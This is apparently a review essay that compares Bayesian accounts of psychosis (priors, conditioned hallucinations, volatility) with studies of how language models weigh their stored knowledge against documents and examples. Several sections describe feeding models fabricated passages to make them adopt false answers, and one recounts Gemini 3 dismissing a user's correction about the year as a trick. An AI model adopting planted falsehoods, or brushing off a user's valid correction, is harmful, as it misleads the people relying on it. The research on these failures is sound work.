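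*Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals* (Rohe, Hesse and colleagues, 2024) reports this experiment with 17 patients with schizophrenia and 23 controls, using one to four flashes and one to four beeps. Both groups combined the signals when the numbers were close and separated them when they were far apart, and both relied more on the beeps, which people can count more accurately. The groups started with similar expectations about whether flashes and beeps belonged together. Patients differed only in relying slightly more on their prior expectations about the number of flashes or beeps, which is the reverse of the Fisher result.

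So schizophrenia doesn't involve a general inability to weigh signals by their reliability. The result is weaker evidence about delusions, because the patients were taking medication and had few psychotic symptoms at the time, and the fault may appear only during acute illness. Counting flashes is also very different from deciding that a stranger's cough and a passing car are part of the same plot, although both involve judging whether signals have a common source.

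### Hearing tones that were never played

The main evidence for strong priors comes from an experiment that makes people hallucinate. Ellson invented the method in the 1940s, according to *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, and Powers, Mathys and Corlett revived it with computational modelling in 2017. *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* describes their procedure. Participants see a checkerboard, often together with a tone so faint that they can barely hear it, and press a button to show whether they heard the tone, holding it longer the more confident they are. As the session goes on, more and more checkerboards appear without a tone.

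Everyone confidently reported some tones that had not been played. People with a history of hallucinations reported them much more often, and in the model of their answers, this was because they relied too heavily on the learned link between checkerboard and tone. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* adds that people at high risk of psychosis also show the effect more strongly.

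Hallucinations could come from desires as well as strong priors. In *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025) describe someone in a noisy subway station who thinks they hear their name. Expecting a friend to call would make them more likely to report hearing it, and so would wanting it to be true. The two possibilities involve different dopamine pathways and would call for different treatments, but researchers usually study sensory expectations in one kind of experiment and rewards in another. Buck and colleagues argue for experiments that test the rival theories together.

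Pokorny, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Psychosis Risk is Associated with Increased Multimodal Reports of Socially Salient Content*, tested over 800 adolescents and young adults, many of them at risk of psychosis. Participants looked at stark black-and-white pictures of faces, some of them upside down, and listened to distorted recordings of sentences. Those who reported more faces also tended to report more speech, with a correlation of 0.33. A score that combined the two had a correlation of 0.23 with psychotic symptoms, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in symptoms. When the researchers considered all the symptoms together, only unusual perceptions, and not delusional ideas, predicted the score.

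Pokorny and colleagues interpret this as a strong expectation of faces and voices, but acknowledge that some people may just be more willing to answer yes. The pictures really did contain faces and the recordings really did contain speech, so yes was the correct answer. If the people who said yes most often did have a strong prior, it helped them here. People with chronic schizophrenia tend to report *fewer* faces in this task, perhaps because they have trouble assembling the parts of a picture.

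### The answer changes with the task

These findings could be reconciled if delusions involve weak priors and hallucinations involve strong ones. But in the Fisher task, over-counting evidence was associated with both symptoms, so the findings may depend as much on the type of task as on the type of symptom.

In *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures*, Tarasi and Romei (2026) gave healthy adults one of two visual tasks. In one, 80 people looked for faint grey circles in a checkerboard. In the other, 62 people judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. Before each trial, a cue showed how likely each answer was. In both tasks, people who reported more psychosis-like experiences relied less on what was on the screen and more on the cue. The Fisher task has a similar sequence, with a hint about the odds followed by the evidence,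 but its result was the opposite. However, Tarasi and Romei's participants were healthy, and their stimuli were barely visible, while the fish in the Fisher task are easy to see.

Earlier trials influenced responses differently in the two tasks. Normally, a circle on one trial makes people a little less likely to report one on the next. This effect was weaker in the psychosis-prone participants. In the dots task, they instead tended to switch from their previous answer. A single setting for "reliance on the past" would not describe both results.

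Murphy, Krkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal*, used a task in which the source of the evidence could change mid-trial. They asked 90 people from the general population to imagine two footballers with poor aim, each kicking towards a different goal. Participants saw where up to ten balls landed and had to say who had kicked the last one. The players had a 10% chance of swapping after each kick. A good strategy is to build up a belief while the kicks agree and drop it quickly when they stop agreeing, so the right weight for a new kick keeps changing. The most psychosis-prone fifth of participants adjusted less flexibly, and late kicks had too little influence on their answers. In the Fisher task, by contrast, patients gave later information too much weight.

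*Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* suggests that findings may conflict partly because the priors come from different sources. An expectation that an experimenter has just supplied may behave differently from one the person already had. If so, there is no single "weight of the prior", and we can learn little from a measurement made with baskets about a belief someone has held for years.

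### Expecting the world to change

All of these studies compare people who differ in many ways. Treatment offers a better test, because if a faulty weight maintains a delusion, the weight should move toward normal as the delusion fades.

Sheffield, Sloan and colleagues (2025), in *Prior Expectations of Volatility Following Psychotherapy for Delusions*, tested this for expected volatility, which is how often a person expects the world to change. Someone who expects constant change has reason to distrust old beliefs and react strongly to new events. For example, if a friend changes jobs every month, what you knew last month about where they work is probably out of date. Earlier studies had found expectations of constant change in people with paranoia.

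The trial enrolled 62 people with persistent persecutory delusions. The researchers randomly assigned 32 to a form of cognitive behavioural therapy and 30 to befriending, in which a therapist talked with them about neutral topics. Both lasted eight weeks. Participants played a card game before and after, in which they had to find the best of three decks, and the best deck changed without warning. A model estimated from their choices how much change they had expected at the start.

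In both groups, delusions became much less severe and expectations of volatility fell moderately. Neither therapy did better on either measure. Expectations of volatility did not fall in a separate group of 27 healthy people who played the game twice, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the change.

The evidence linking these expectations to delusions was weaker. Changes in expected volatility went with changes in psychotic symptoms overall, but not with changes in the severity of the specific delusion each patient had named at the start, which was one of the trial's main outcomes. Because both groups improved and no patients went without therapy, the trial can't show that therapy lowered the expectations, or that lowering them helped. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that talking to a friendly person every week may have reduced paranoia by itself. The results also fit poorly with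 the football experiment, where psychosis-prone participants gave the latest evidence less weight, because people who expect frequent change should give it more.

### Reasons for keeping a delusion

Friendly company could help for reasons unrelated to precision. Lincoln and colleagues reviewed 74 accounts of why delusions persist and classed only 18 as Bayesian. They classed 25 as cognitive-behavioural, 11 as neurobiological, and the rest as based on motivation (8), associative learning (6) or social life (6). These labels understate how common the non-Bayesian ideas are, since most of the 74 accounts give some role to avoidance or to reinforcement, in which a belief grows stronger because it brings a reward.

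The reward may be relief. Someone who has felt for weeks that something is wrong finally has an explanation, and even a frightening one can be better than confusion. Or the delusion may protect self-esteem, if it blames a failure on enemies. Avoidance keeps people from evidence against the delusion. A man who thinks his neighbours want to hurt him stays indoors, so he never has the uneventful conversation with them that might change his mind. His relationships can also make things worse. If he accuses the neighbours, they may really turn against him, and if he loses touch with his friends, nobody is left to disagree with him.

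Avoidance could preserve a delusion even in someone who weighs evidence perfectly, because they never encounter the evidence against it. Lincoln and colleagues note that avoidance can't be the whole explanation, since some patients continue to see other people and some delusions are grandiose rather than frightening. The reviewers found most of the proposed factors plausible and correlated with delusions, but no account fully supported. They knew of no study showing that correcting a proposed reasoning deficit greatly affects whether a delusion persists.

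### What can carry over to another system

Studies find that, depending on the task, people with psychosis or prone to it give priors too little weight, slightly too much, or much too much. Anyone who claims that a language model misweights priors in the same way as patients would therefore have to say which patients and which experiment. Explanations of delusion based on relief, fear or loneliness don't apply to a language model without some reason to think that it has an equivalent of those feelings.

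The methods transfer much better to language models. The simple Bayes model of the Fisher task is the same log-odds sum that describes an ideal response to a document, so a researcher can vary the prior and the evidence separately in any system that gives probabilities. If weak evidence moves the answer by more than its full value, the reason can't be too much trust in a source that looks reliable, so the researcher should check whether the system has counted something twice. The researcher should also vary the order of the prior and the evidence, which was fixed in the Fisher task. Another check, based on the flashes and beeps, is to vary how much the two sources disagree and see whether the system stops combining them when they no longer seem to concern the same thing.

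Even a close match with the patients would need careful interpretation, because the circular model fitted both patients and healthy controls better than weighted Bayes did. A machine that over-counts evidence might therefore resemble the controls as much as the patients.

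## When do language models ignore a document, and when do they defer to it?

Two well-known experiments on knowledge conflict seem to contradict each other. Jeripity Venkata reports that when a passage contradicted what models had learned in training, models in a 2021 experiment kept their trained answers about 47% of the time, while models in a 2023 experiment followed the passage about 96% of the time. This difference may not mean that the 2021 models had much stronger priors, because the two experiments used very different false passages. Later work found that instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and even the phrasing of the question can change the result just as much.

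### Swapped names and invented passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. The model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the United States fought in the First World War. Most of the models were versions of T5, an older language model that the researchers had trained further to answer questions from passages. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated

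memorisation ratio = old answers / (old answers + swapped-in answers)

The ratio leaves out cases in which the model gave some third answer, which happened often.

A single figure such as 47% doesn't show how much the ratio varies. One model's ratio was 29.5% on questions from its own training set, but only 1.5% on questions whose answers did not appear in that set. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest model to 50% or more in much larger ones. It was also higher when the model was trained with passages that were less relevant, so training on poor sources can apparently teach a model to rely on its memory.

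Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names made false passages too easy to spot. In their example, "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the capital of the USA, but the sentence still mentions the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." So they had ChatGPT write whole new passages supporting false answers. In one, Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, has a royal palace and is listed on the government's website.

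They also showed each model its own explanation and dropped any question on which its answer then changed, so that only firm answers remained. The model had to choose between its old answer, the new one and "uncertain". When all the evidence in the prompt contradicted the old answer, ChatGPT kept it 3.7% of the time, which matches the 96% figure. GPT-4 kept it 8.9% of the time and Google's PaLM 2 15.8%. All three had tended to keep their old answers when only a name was changed.

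An ideal reasoner would also treat the two kinds of passage differently. A passage that names London but describes Washington contains evidence for both cities, and the mismatch suggests that somebody has tampered with the text. Ignoring such a passage is reasonable, so the 2021 result doesn't show that models give their priors too much weight.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested part of this explanation on their 31 models. They replaced a one-line falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) that elaborated on it. The probability of the false answer rose in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. But in some models, irrelevant text also increased context-following. In Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, inserting a passage about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised context-following from 29% to 93%. The passage gave no evidence about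 capital cities, so it can't have made the claim more credible. In other model families the same padding had inconsistent effects, lowering context-following by as much as 39 points.

Xie and colleagues also gave models one passage supporting each answer. ChatGPT then kept its original answer 43% of the time and GPT-4 about 65%. The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that agrees with what one already believes, but it may not be a bias, because two equally reliable passages for opposite answers cancel out in log-odds. A reasoner that was confident beforehand should therefore keep its answer nearly every time, and by that standard ChatGPT abandoned its answers too often.

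The effect of passage order is harder to defend, because an ideal reasoner would reach the same conclusion in either order. PaLM 2 kept its old answer 39% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 72% when that passage came second. ChatGPT slightly favoured whichever passage came first.

### After the model has given an answer

In most of these experiments, the model had not yet answered the question when it read the false passage. Jeripity Venkata argues that this matters, and that researchers have been comparing results from three different "regimes". In the first, a document appears alone, and its quality should matter most. In the second, it competes with an answer the model has already given, and the strength of the stored fact should matter most. In the third, the task specifies which source to use.

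To test this, Jeripity Venkata put 450 questions to five models in May 2026. The questions came from PopQA, a collection of factual questions built from the Wikidata database, and were split equally among obscure, moderately popular and famous subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views. For each question, a program drew a false answer at random from the same category, such as another film director, and stated it in one plain sentence. The study took 9,970 calls to the models.

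In the simplest condition, the model read the false sentence and then the question. In the second, the same message began by reminding the model of its answer ("You said ..."). In the third, the conversation already contained the question and the model's answer, and the user's next message introduced the false sentence. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. The last two columns split the third condition by popularity.

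| Model | False sentence alone | After "You said ..." | After its own answer | Own answer, obscure subjects | Own answer, famous subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 |

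All five models followed the false sentence less often after committing to an answer, although Gemini hardly changed. Giving an answer adds no evidence for it, so doing so would not make an ideal reasoner harder to persuade. But commitment may not have caused the whole drop, because the message after the model's answer also contained the words "New source disagrees", which alerted the model to a conflict and appeared in neither of the other conditions.

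In a statistical model of the answers, each unit increase in the logarithm of page views reduced the odds of following the false sentence by 31% to 40%. A precision account would predict this effect of popularity if models hold famous facts more firmly. The evidence for the effect in Gemini was weak and depended on how Jeripity Venkata counted answers that gave neither name.

This result is harder to interpret because many of the stored answers were wrong, and it is sensible to give up a bad guess about an obscure film. Without any document, the models answered only 40% (DeepSeek) to 62% (GPT-5.5) of the questions correctly. Llama showed some sign of giving up wrong answers more readily than right ones. After the "You said ..." reminder, it followed the false sentence on 83% of the questions it had first got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no clear difference.

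Another weakness is that the false answers were random and could be absurd. One named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. A reader may reject such a claim as absurd without having a firm belief about who the father is. Jeripity Venkata therefore removed all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the false sentence even when it appeared alone. The effect of popularity was then smaller but still present.

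The study also has only one author, and most of its questions are about films, books and other creative works. A program scored the answers by matching text, which can miss short surnames. In about a quarter of the replies that followed its own answer, DeepSeek gave neither name, so its low rate of following the context is partly due to hedging.

### Reporting the text or stating a belief

All of these results may have a simpler explanation. A model that answers "London" after reading that London is the capital of Poland may be reporting what the text says, as a pupil does in a reading test. In that case, its estimate of the truth may not have changed.

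Jeripity Venkata tested this with 100 of the questions and two instructions. When the prompt told the models to answer only from the document, all five followed the false sentence 100% of the time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, with the false sentence still present, the rate fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude, 12% for Gemini, 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek. No other change in the study had such a large effect. Gemini had followed the false sentence about 95% of the time or more in every earlier condition, so it evidently followed the document by default even though it was able to answer otherwise.

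However, the own-knowledge instruction changed the task and also included a warning that the document "may contain errors", which is information about the document's reliability. Under a precision account, that warning should reduce context-following even if the task stayed the same.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that wording had large effects even without any such warning. They gave models a false statement about a capital, followed by either a plain question or an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of ...". In Qwen3-14B, changing only this ending changed reliance on the remembered capital by 95 percentage points. Neither ending indicates how reliable the false statement is.

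In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that a clear instruction does not settle every conflict between what a model knows and what it reads. They collected questions on which a model consistently endorsed one answer and rejected the alternative. They paired each question with a passage that agreed with the model's answer, a plausible passage that contradicted it, and an absurd passage that contradicted it, such as one in which a dance party made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars.

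The models used these passages in five tasks. They had to copy out a sentence, answer from the passage alone, answer from their own knowledge alone, combine the two sources, or deal with two passages that disagreed. Conflict made little difference to copying, but it lowered scores on the other tasks. When GPT-5.2 had to rely on the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with it. When it had to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, the results were:

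| Passage beside the question | GPT-5.2's accuracy when using its own knowledge |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the model's answer | 89.2% |
| Contradicts it plausibly | 33.7% |
| Contradicts it absurdly | 71.8% |

So the document and the model's own knowledge each influenced answers that should have come only from the other. Firmer instructions did not prevent this. In Mistral-7B, a smaller model, plausible contradictions lowered accuracy most on the task that called for the model's own knowledge, whether the prompt used "You MUST" or "Try to". Its accuracy on that task fell further, from 18% to 6%, when the researchers added an explanation of why the contradictory answer was right.

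Differences in the models, texts and prompts may explain why GPT-5.2's 33.7% is so far from the result for GPT-5.5, which followed a false sentence only 6% of the time under a similar instruction. The plausible passages given to GPT-5.2 came from collections of questions on which real sources disagree, and they are far more convincing than a random name in a single sentence. GPT-5.2's prompt also lacked the warning about errors.

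Sun and colleagues found a related problem when GPT-4o graded other models' answers against an answer key. One question asked whether people can treat toothache at home, and the key was "Yes". The model's answer agreed, but it also repeated a passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was harmful. This was a mistake under the rules of the exercise, although few users would want a model to accept such advice.

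A precision account that gives each model a single weight cannot explain rates that run from 6% to 100% on the same facts. The instruction seems to determine whether the model answers about the text or about the world, and the prior should matter only when it answers about the world. So a model that often follows the context under a neutral prompt does not necessarily have a weak prior.

But reporting alone also doesn't explain all the results. When models had to use their own knowledge, they still followed the false sentence less often on famous subjects. Claude followed it on 12% of the obscure questions and none of the famous ones, and Llama on 56% and 27%, though each group had only about 33 questions. The plausibility of a passage also affected GPT-5.2 when it was supposed to ignore the passage, which should not have happened if it were only following instructions.

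### Which beliefs resist?

Measuring a model's confidence before it reads anything is the most direct way to look for the influence of a prior. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) did this with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. They recorded each model's answer without a document and, for three of the six models, the probability it assigned to the words of that answer. They then supplied a document containing either the correct answer or an altered one.

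On one question, about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o first answered 20 milligrams. It changed its answer to match the document when the document gave the correct figure of 30, and also when it gave a false figure of 45. When the document gave 3 or 300, GPT-4o answered 20 again. Across the questions, models generally followed altered documents less often the further the false value was from the truth.

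Models also followed documents less often when they had been more confident in their first answer. For every 10-point increase in that answer's probability, the rate at which they followed documents fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. A precision account predicts this decrease, but its size is hard to interpret. With two possible answers and equally reliable documents, an ideal reasoner would always follow the document until its own confidence exceeded the documents' reliability, and never follow it above that point. The gradual decrease could mean that models respond too weakly to their own confidence, or only that the documents varied in plausibility.

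It could also mean that the probabilities measured confidence badly. Llama 3 gave its first answers an average probability of 73%, but only 23% of them were correct. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, which averaged 68% and got 47% correct. An experimenter who put Llama 3's probabilities into the log-odds sum would conclude that the model should resist documents far more often than its knowledge justifies.

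In most of the errors in ClashEval, a model replaced its own correct answer with a false one from the document. This happened in 31% (Claude Opus) to 63% (GPT-3.5) of the cases where only the model's first answer was right. When only the document was right, the six models kept their own wrong answer in 4% to 7% of cases. Wu and colleagues deliberately included many false documents, so these figures don't show how often either error happens in ordinary use. The standard prompt also told the models to use the retrieved text. When a looser prompt let GPT-4 use its own judgement, it followed documents less often, and its confidence had more effect on whether it did.

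Other studies estimate a model's confidence indirectly, from measures such as the popularity of a subject, and their results conflict. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept its answer about 80% of the time on the most popular questions when the prompt contained evidence for both sides. Fouilhé and colleagues found that how often a country's name appears in text had a clear effect in 17 of their 31 models, but none in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. They suggest that models trained on very large amounts of text may store even obscure facts firmly, in which case popularity would no longer predict confidence. Their word counts may also not match the word frequencies in Qwen3's training data, which is not public.

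Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, tested instead whether a fact's changeability affects how easily a document can update a model's answer. The holder of a political office changes, for example, so the training data contain several answers to the same question, and the model may have absorbed all of them. The researchers estimated changeability from the number of edits to each fact in Wikidata, and tested three models of about seven billion parameters. Changeable facts were harder to update than facts that never change, even though changeable facts need updating most often.

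The researchers also tried to measure the model's uncertainty directly, using semantic entropy. They sampled many answers to the same question, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and calculated

semantic entropy ≈ −(1/V) × Σ log p(g)

Here V is the number of groups and p(g) is the total probability of the answers in group g. If every answer means the same thing, the entropy is zero. If the answers split evenly between two meanings, it is about 0.69. Entropy hardly predicted how far a document moved the model, even though high entropy should mark an uncertain belief that new evidence can easily change. Jeripity Venkata quotes correlations from this work of −0.27 for changeability, −0.10 for popularity and 0.003 for semantic entropy.

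This result does not fit a precision account well, but part of it may come from how Marjanović and colleagues measured persuasion. Their score records how far the model's whole distribution of answers shifts after it reads the document. The shift is large when nearly all the probability moves from Paris to Néma, but much smaller when the probability was already split between two prime ministers and the document moves it to one of them. Changeable facts could therefore get low scores even when the model ends up giving the document's answer.

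Jeripity Venkata tested changeability on the PopQA questions and found no effect after controlling for popularity. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because most of those questions have permanent answers, such as the director of a film, and the study counted edits to a subject's whole Wikidata entry rather than to the fact in question.

### How the claim is worded

A model's response to a claim depends on how the claim is stated, even when the fact is the same. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 different ways and showed them to open models with up to 30 billion parameters. They used only facts that a model could already state correctly on its own. After a claim that London is the capital of France, for example, they asked separately whether the capital was London and whether it was Paris. They counted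 the model as following the claim only if it answered yes to London and no to Paris.

Some of the differences look like sensible judgements of reliability. Across 16 models, claims that cited an authority were more persuasive than average, while claims that contained "might" or reported only what the speaker's brother believes were less persuasive.

Other differences probably reflect what the sentences mean. "Suppose London is the capital of France" is a request to accept a premise, and this form was among the more persuasive. Counterfactuals were among the least persuasive, but the model is right to ignore a statement about what would be true if Berlin weren't Germany's capital, because it doesn't assert anything about the real capital of France.

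Neither explanation accounts for the effect of the tone people use with small children. "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London" was one of the most persuasive forms, although it gives no better reason to believe the claim than a plain statement does. If a model's estimate of reliability produces this effect, it depends on the wrong features of the text.

Du and colleagues also found that larger models generally followed false claims less, as did models that were further trained to follow instructions. But the instruction-trained version of Qwen3-8B followed them about 18% more often than the original. Fouilhé and colleagues found that such training has no consistent effect. It lowered reliance on memory by about 13 points on average in Qwen3 but raised it by 21 points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3.

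### Real documents and public failures

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers or their programs made up the falsehoods. Augenstein describes a study by her group that used real documents retrieved to check claims. The documents rarely conflicted with the models' knowledge, and the models rejected them less often than experiments with synthetic text had suggested. The models relied most on articles from fact-checking sites, perhaps because these discuss the claim directly and assertively. References to outside sources made little difference, whereas citing an authority did make a difference in Du and colleagues' short claims.

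Real searches also return several documents at once. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the one with the false answer, GPT-4o adopted the falsehood 38% of the time instead of 58%. A 2024 study by Kortukov and colleagues, cited by Sun and colleagues, found that models updated their answers fairly reliably from real documents, but were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the text. A report that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final would have this problem if the model believed Argentina had won, because the report names both teams.

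In 2024, Google's AI-generated search summaries recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to false or satirical web pages among the search results. The summaries may well reflect what those pages said rather than what the model believed, because they are meant to condense search results. Nobody seems to have established how the same model would have answered without those pages, so it isn't certain that there was a knowledge conflict.

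In November 2025, Gemini 3 kept telling Andrej Karpathy that the year was still 2024. This is harder to explain as reporting, because Karpathy was trying to correct the model's date and had not asked it to summarise the articles he supplied. The model had also already committed to an answer. Its replies treated the articles as part of a trick, which corresponds to a very low reliability in the log-odds sum. With only two candidate years, an article equally likely to be right or wrong adds log(0.5/0.5), or zero, to the log-odds. If the model treated the articles as that unreliable, supplying more of them could not have changed its answer.

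## Do language models weigh a belief by the evidence behind it?

The psychiatric theory can apply to language models only if they have something that works like precision, such as the 4 attached to the expectation of 20 degrees in the thermometer example. Some of a language model's answers are harder to change than others, but this alone doesn't show that the model has anything like precision. Researchers who look for it mostly use coin tosses and yes-or-no questions, because they can then control nearly all the evidence and calculate what an ideal reasoner would do with it.

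### Examples as evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) treats two ways of changing a model's behaviour as changes in what it believes. One is to fill the prompt with examples. The other, activation steering, alters the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it reads. The researcher averages the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts, then adds a multiple of the difference between the two averages while the model runs.

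In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, read up to 128 questions about whether it would say a certain statement. Each question came with the answer that a particular character, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, would give. The researchers then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in the same character, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of the character = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

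N is the number of examples, m is the steering strength, and b is the log-odds of the character before any examples or steering. The fit also sets a, γ and α.

Suppose b is −6, γ is 1, α is 0.5 and there is no steering. After 9 examples the log-odds are −3, and the model answers in character about 5% of the time. After 36 examples the log-odds are zero and the probability is 50%, and after 81 examples it is about 95%. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, changing little at first and then quickly. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds would move the halfway point from 36 examples to 16.

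The equation fits very well. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit, and its predictions of how many examples the character needed to take over correlated at 0.97 with the actual numbers. But it describes averages over many prompts, covers only the choice between a character and its absence, and breaks down when the steering is too strong. In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

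For an ideal reasoner, each independent example adds the same amount to the log-odds, so α would be zero. With α at 0.5, doubling the total change in log-odds takes four times as many examples. Giving less weight to later examples may not be a fault, because a reader who has seen ninety-nine answers from one character learns little from the hundredth.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the model's prior because it shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. A constant shift unrelated to belief would fit the equation equally well. The equation also has no separate term for precision, because it describes a choice between only two possibilities.

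### Do models follow Bayes' rule?

A coin with an unknown bias makes it possible to separate a belief from its firmness. After seeing k heads in n tosses, an observer who began with no idea of the bias should predict heads with probability

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that tosses in the prompt moved models' predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires, although the models started out biased towards heads. The best fit came from a version of the rule that, at each new toss, multiplies the weight of all earlier tosses by a factor between 0.31 and 0.91, depending on the model. This limits how firm a belief can become. With a factor of 0.91, even a thousand tosses count for no more than about 11, and with 0.31 they count for fewer than two. However, the simulated coin changed its bias halfway through, so it made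 sense to discount old tosses.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether a model's predictions shift when it is given data it invented itself. Suppose a model has seen the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and invents results for the other 50. The invented results add no information, so on average they should not change the model's prediction for the next real patient. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all violated it in some settings, mostly when they generated long sequences, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayes' rule requires.

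In newer tests, models also depart from the rule. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open models a hundred tosses, one per turn of a conversation. The smaller models' predictions stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 100%.

Most of these studies compare a model's current prediction with the correct one. Falck and colleagues point out that a single prediction of the next toss can't show how uncertain the model is about the coin.

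### One head in two, or twenty in forty

Someone who has seen one head in two tosses should predict heads with probability 0.5, and so should someone who has seen twenty heads in forty. If the next toss is heads, the first person's prediction should rise to 0.6 and the second person's only to about 0.51. Their beliefs differ in precision, which is the inverse of the variance of each person's beliefs about the coin's bias. Before the extra toss, precision is 20 for the first person and 172 for the second.

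In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the current prediction the content of a belief. The belief's weight is the number of new observations it counts for, which should be 2 for the first person and 40 for the second. They measured both content and weight in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters.

The models received evidence about a coin in several forms. A record listed the tosses in order, and a summary gave only the totals, such as 48 heads and 16 tails. The two should have the same effect, because the order of independent tosses doesn't matter. Other prompts quoted a source's estimate of the coin's bias or told the model to assume a particular bias.

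The researchers then added new tosses, usually sixteen, of which 25% or 75% were heads. Before and after, they asked either how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses or how likely heads was on the next toss. Both questions have the same correct answer, apart from the units. To find the weight, they fitted

new prediction = c + a·π + S·κ

Here π is the proportion of heads in the old evidence, κ is the proportion in the new tosses, and c is a constant. The slope a shows how much of the old belief remains, and S shows how strongly the new tosses affect the answer. The weight is

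w = m·a / S

where m is the number of new tosses. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64. A model with a at 0.5 and S at 0.4 would have a weight of 20, as if it had seen only twenty tosses.

If a model pulls all its answers towards 50%, both slopes shrink by the same factor and w stays the same. But w doesn't distinguish between giving the old evidence too much weight and giving the new tosses too little. The Gaussian equation has the same limitation, because how far the mean moves depends only on the ratio of the two precisions. If each new toss counts as one unit of precision, w corresponds to the precision of the prior.

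### What sixty-four tosses were worth

The nine models counted 64 tosses as 20 to 53 observations when the tosses were given as a record, and as 9 to 151 when they were given as a summary. The table shows five of the larger models. The number before the B in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Record, next hundred tosses | Summary, next hundred tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
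|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Every figure should be 64. The average error was a factor of 2.1 in the models of up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest, so larger models were no more accurate. When asked about the next toss, the three largest treated a record and its summary nearly alike, but they gave both too little weight.

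Li and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that doesn't require fitting slopes. They chose records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to estimates within two percentage points of each other, then added the same 16 new tosses to each. In four of the six smaller models, the estimate based on the summary then moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. The two estimates moved equally far only in Qwen3-32B, and when asked the other question, that model gave the summary five times the weight of the record.

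The models use the number of tosses in a summary, but not consistently. A summary of 64 tosses should have eight times the weight of a summary of 8. In the three smallest models, its weight was only 0.7 to 3.5 times as large, depending on the model and the question. When the question was about the next hundred tosses, the ratio was about 5 in Qwen3-32B and 15 in Qwen3.8-27B.

The presentation of the evidence also affected predictions. When sixteen new tosses appeared on a separate line, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next outcome tracked them with a slope of 0.36, nearly twice the ideal 0.20. When the same tosses continued the line of the original record, the slope was zero. In another test, some models' predictions shifted about twice as far when the new evidence was given as a count instead of a list.

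Whether a model changed its belief at all could depend on how the question was worded. After a source had stated a coin's bias, sixteen contrary tosses did not change Llama-3.1-8B's answer about the next hundred tosses. When the question was about the next toss, the model gave the source's statement as much weight as 54 observed tosses. The other five models that Li and colleagues ran themselves also revised the source's figure more readily when asked about the next toss.

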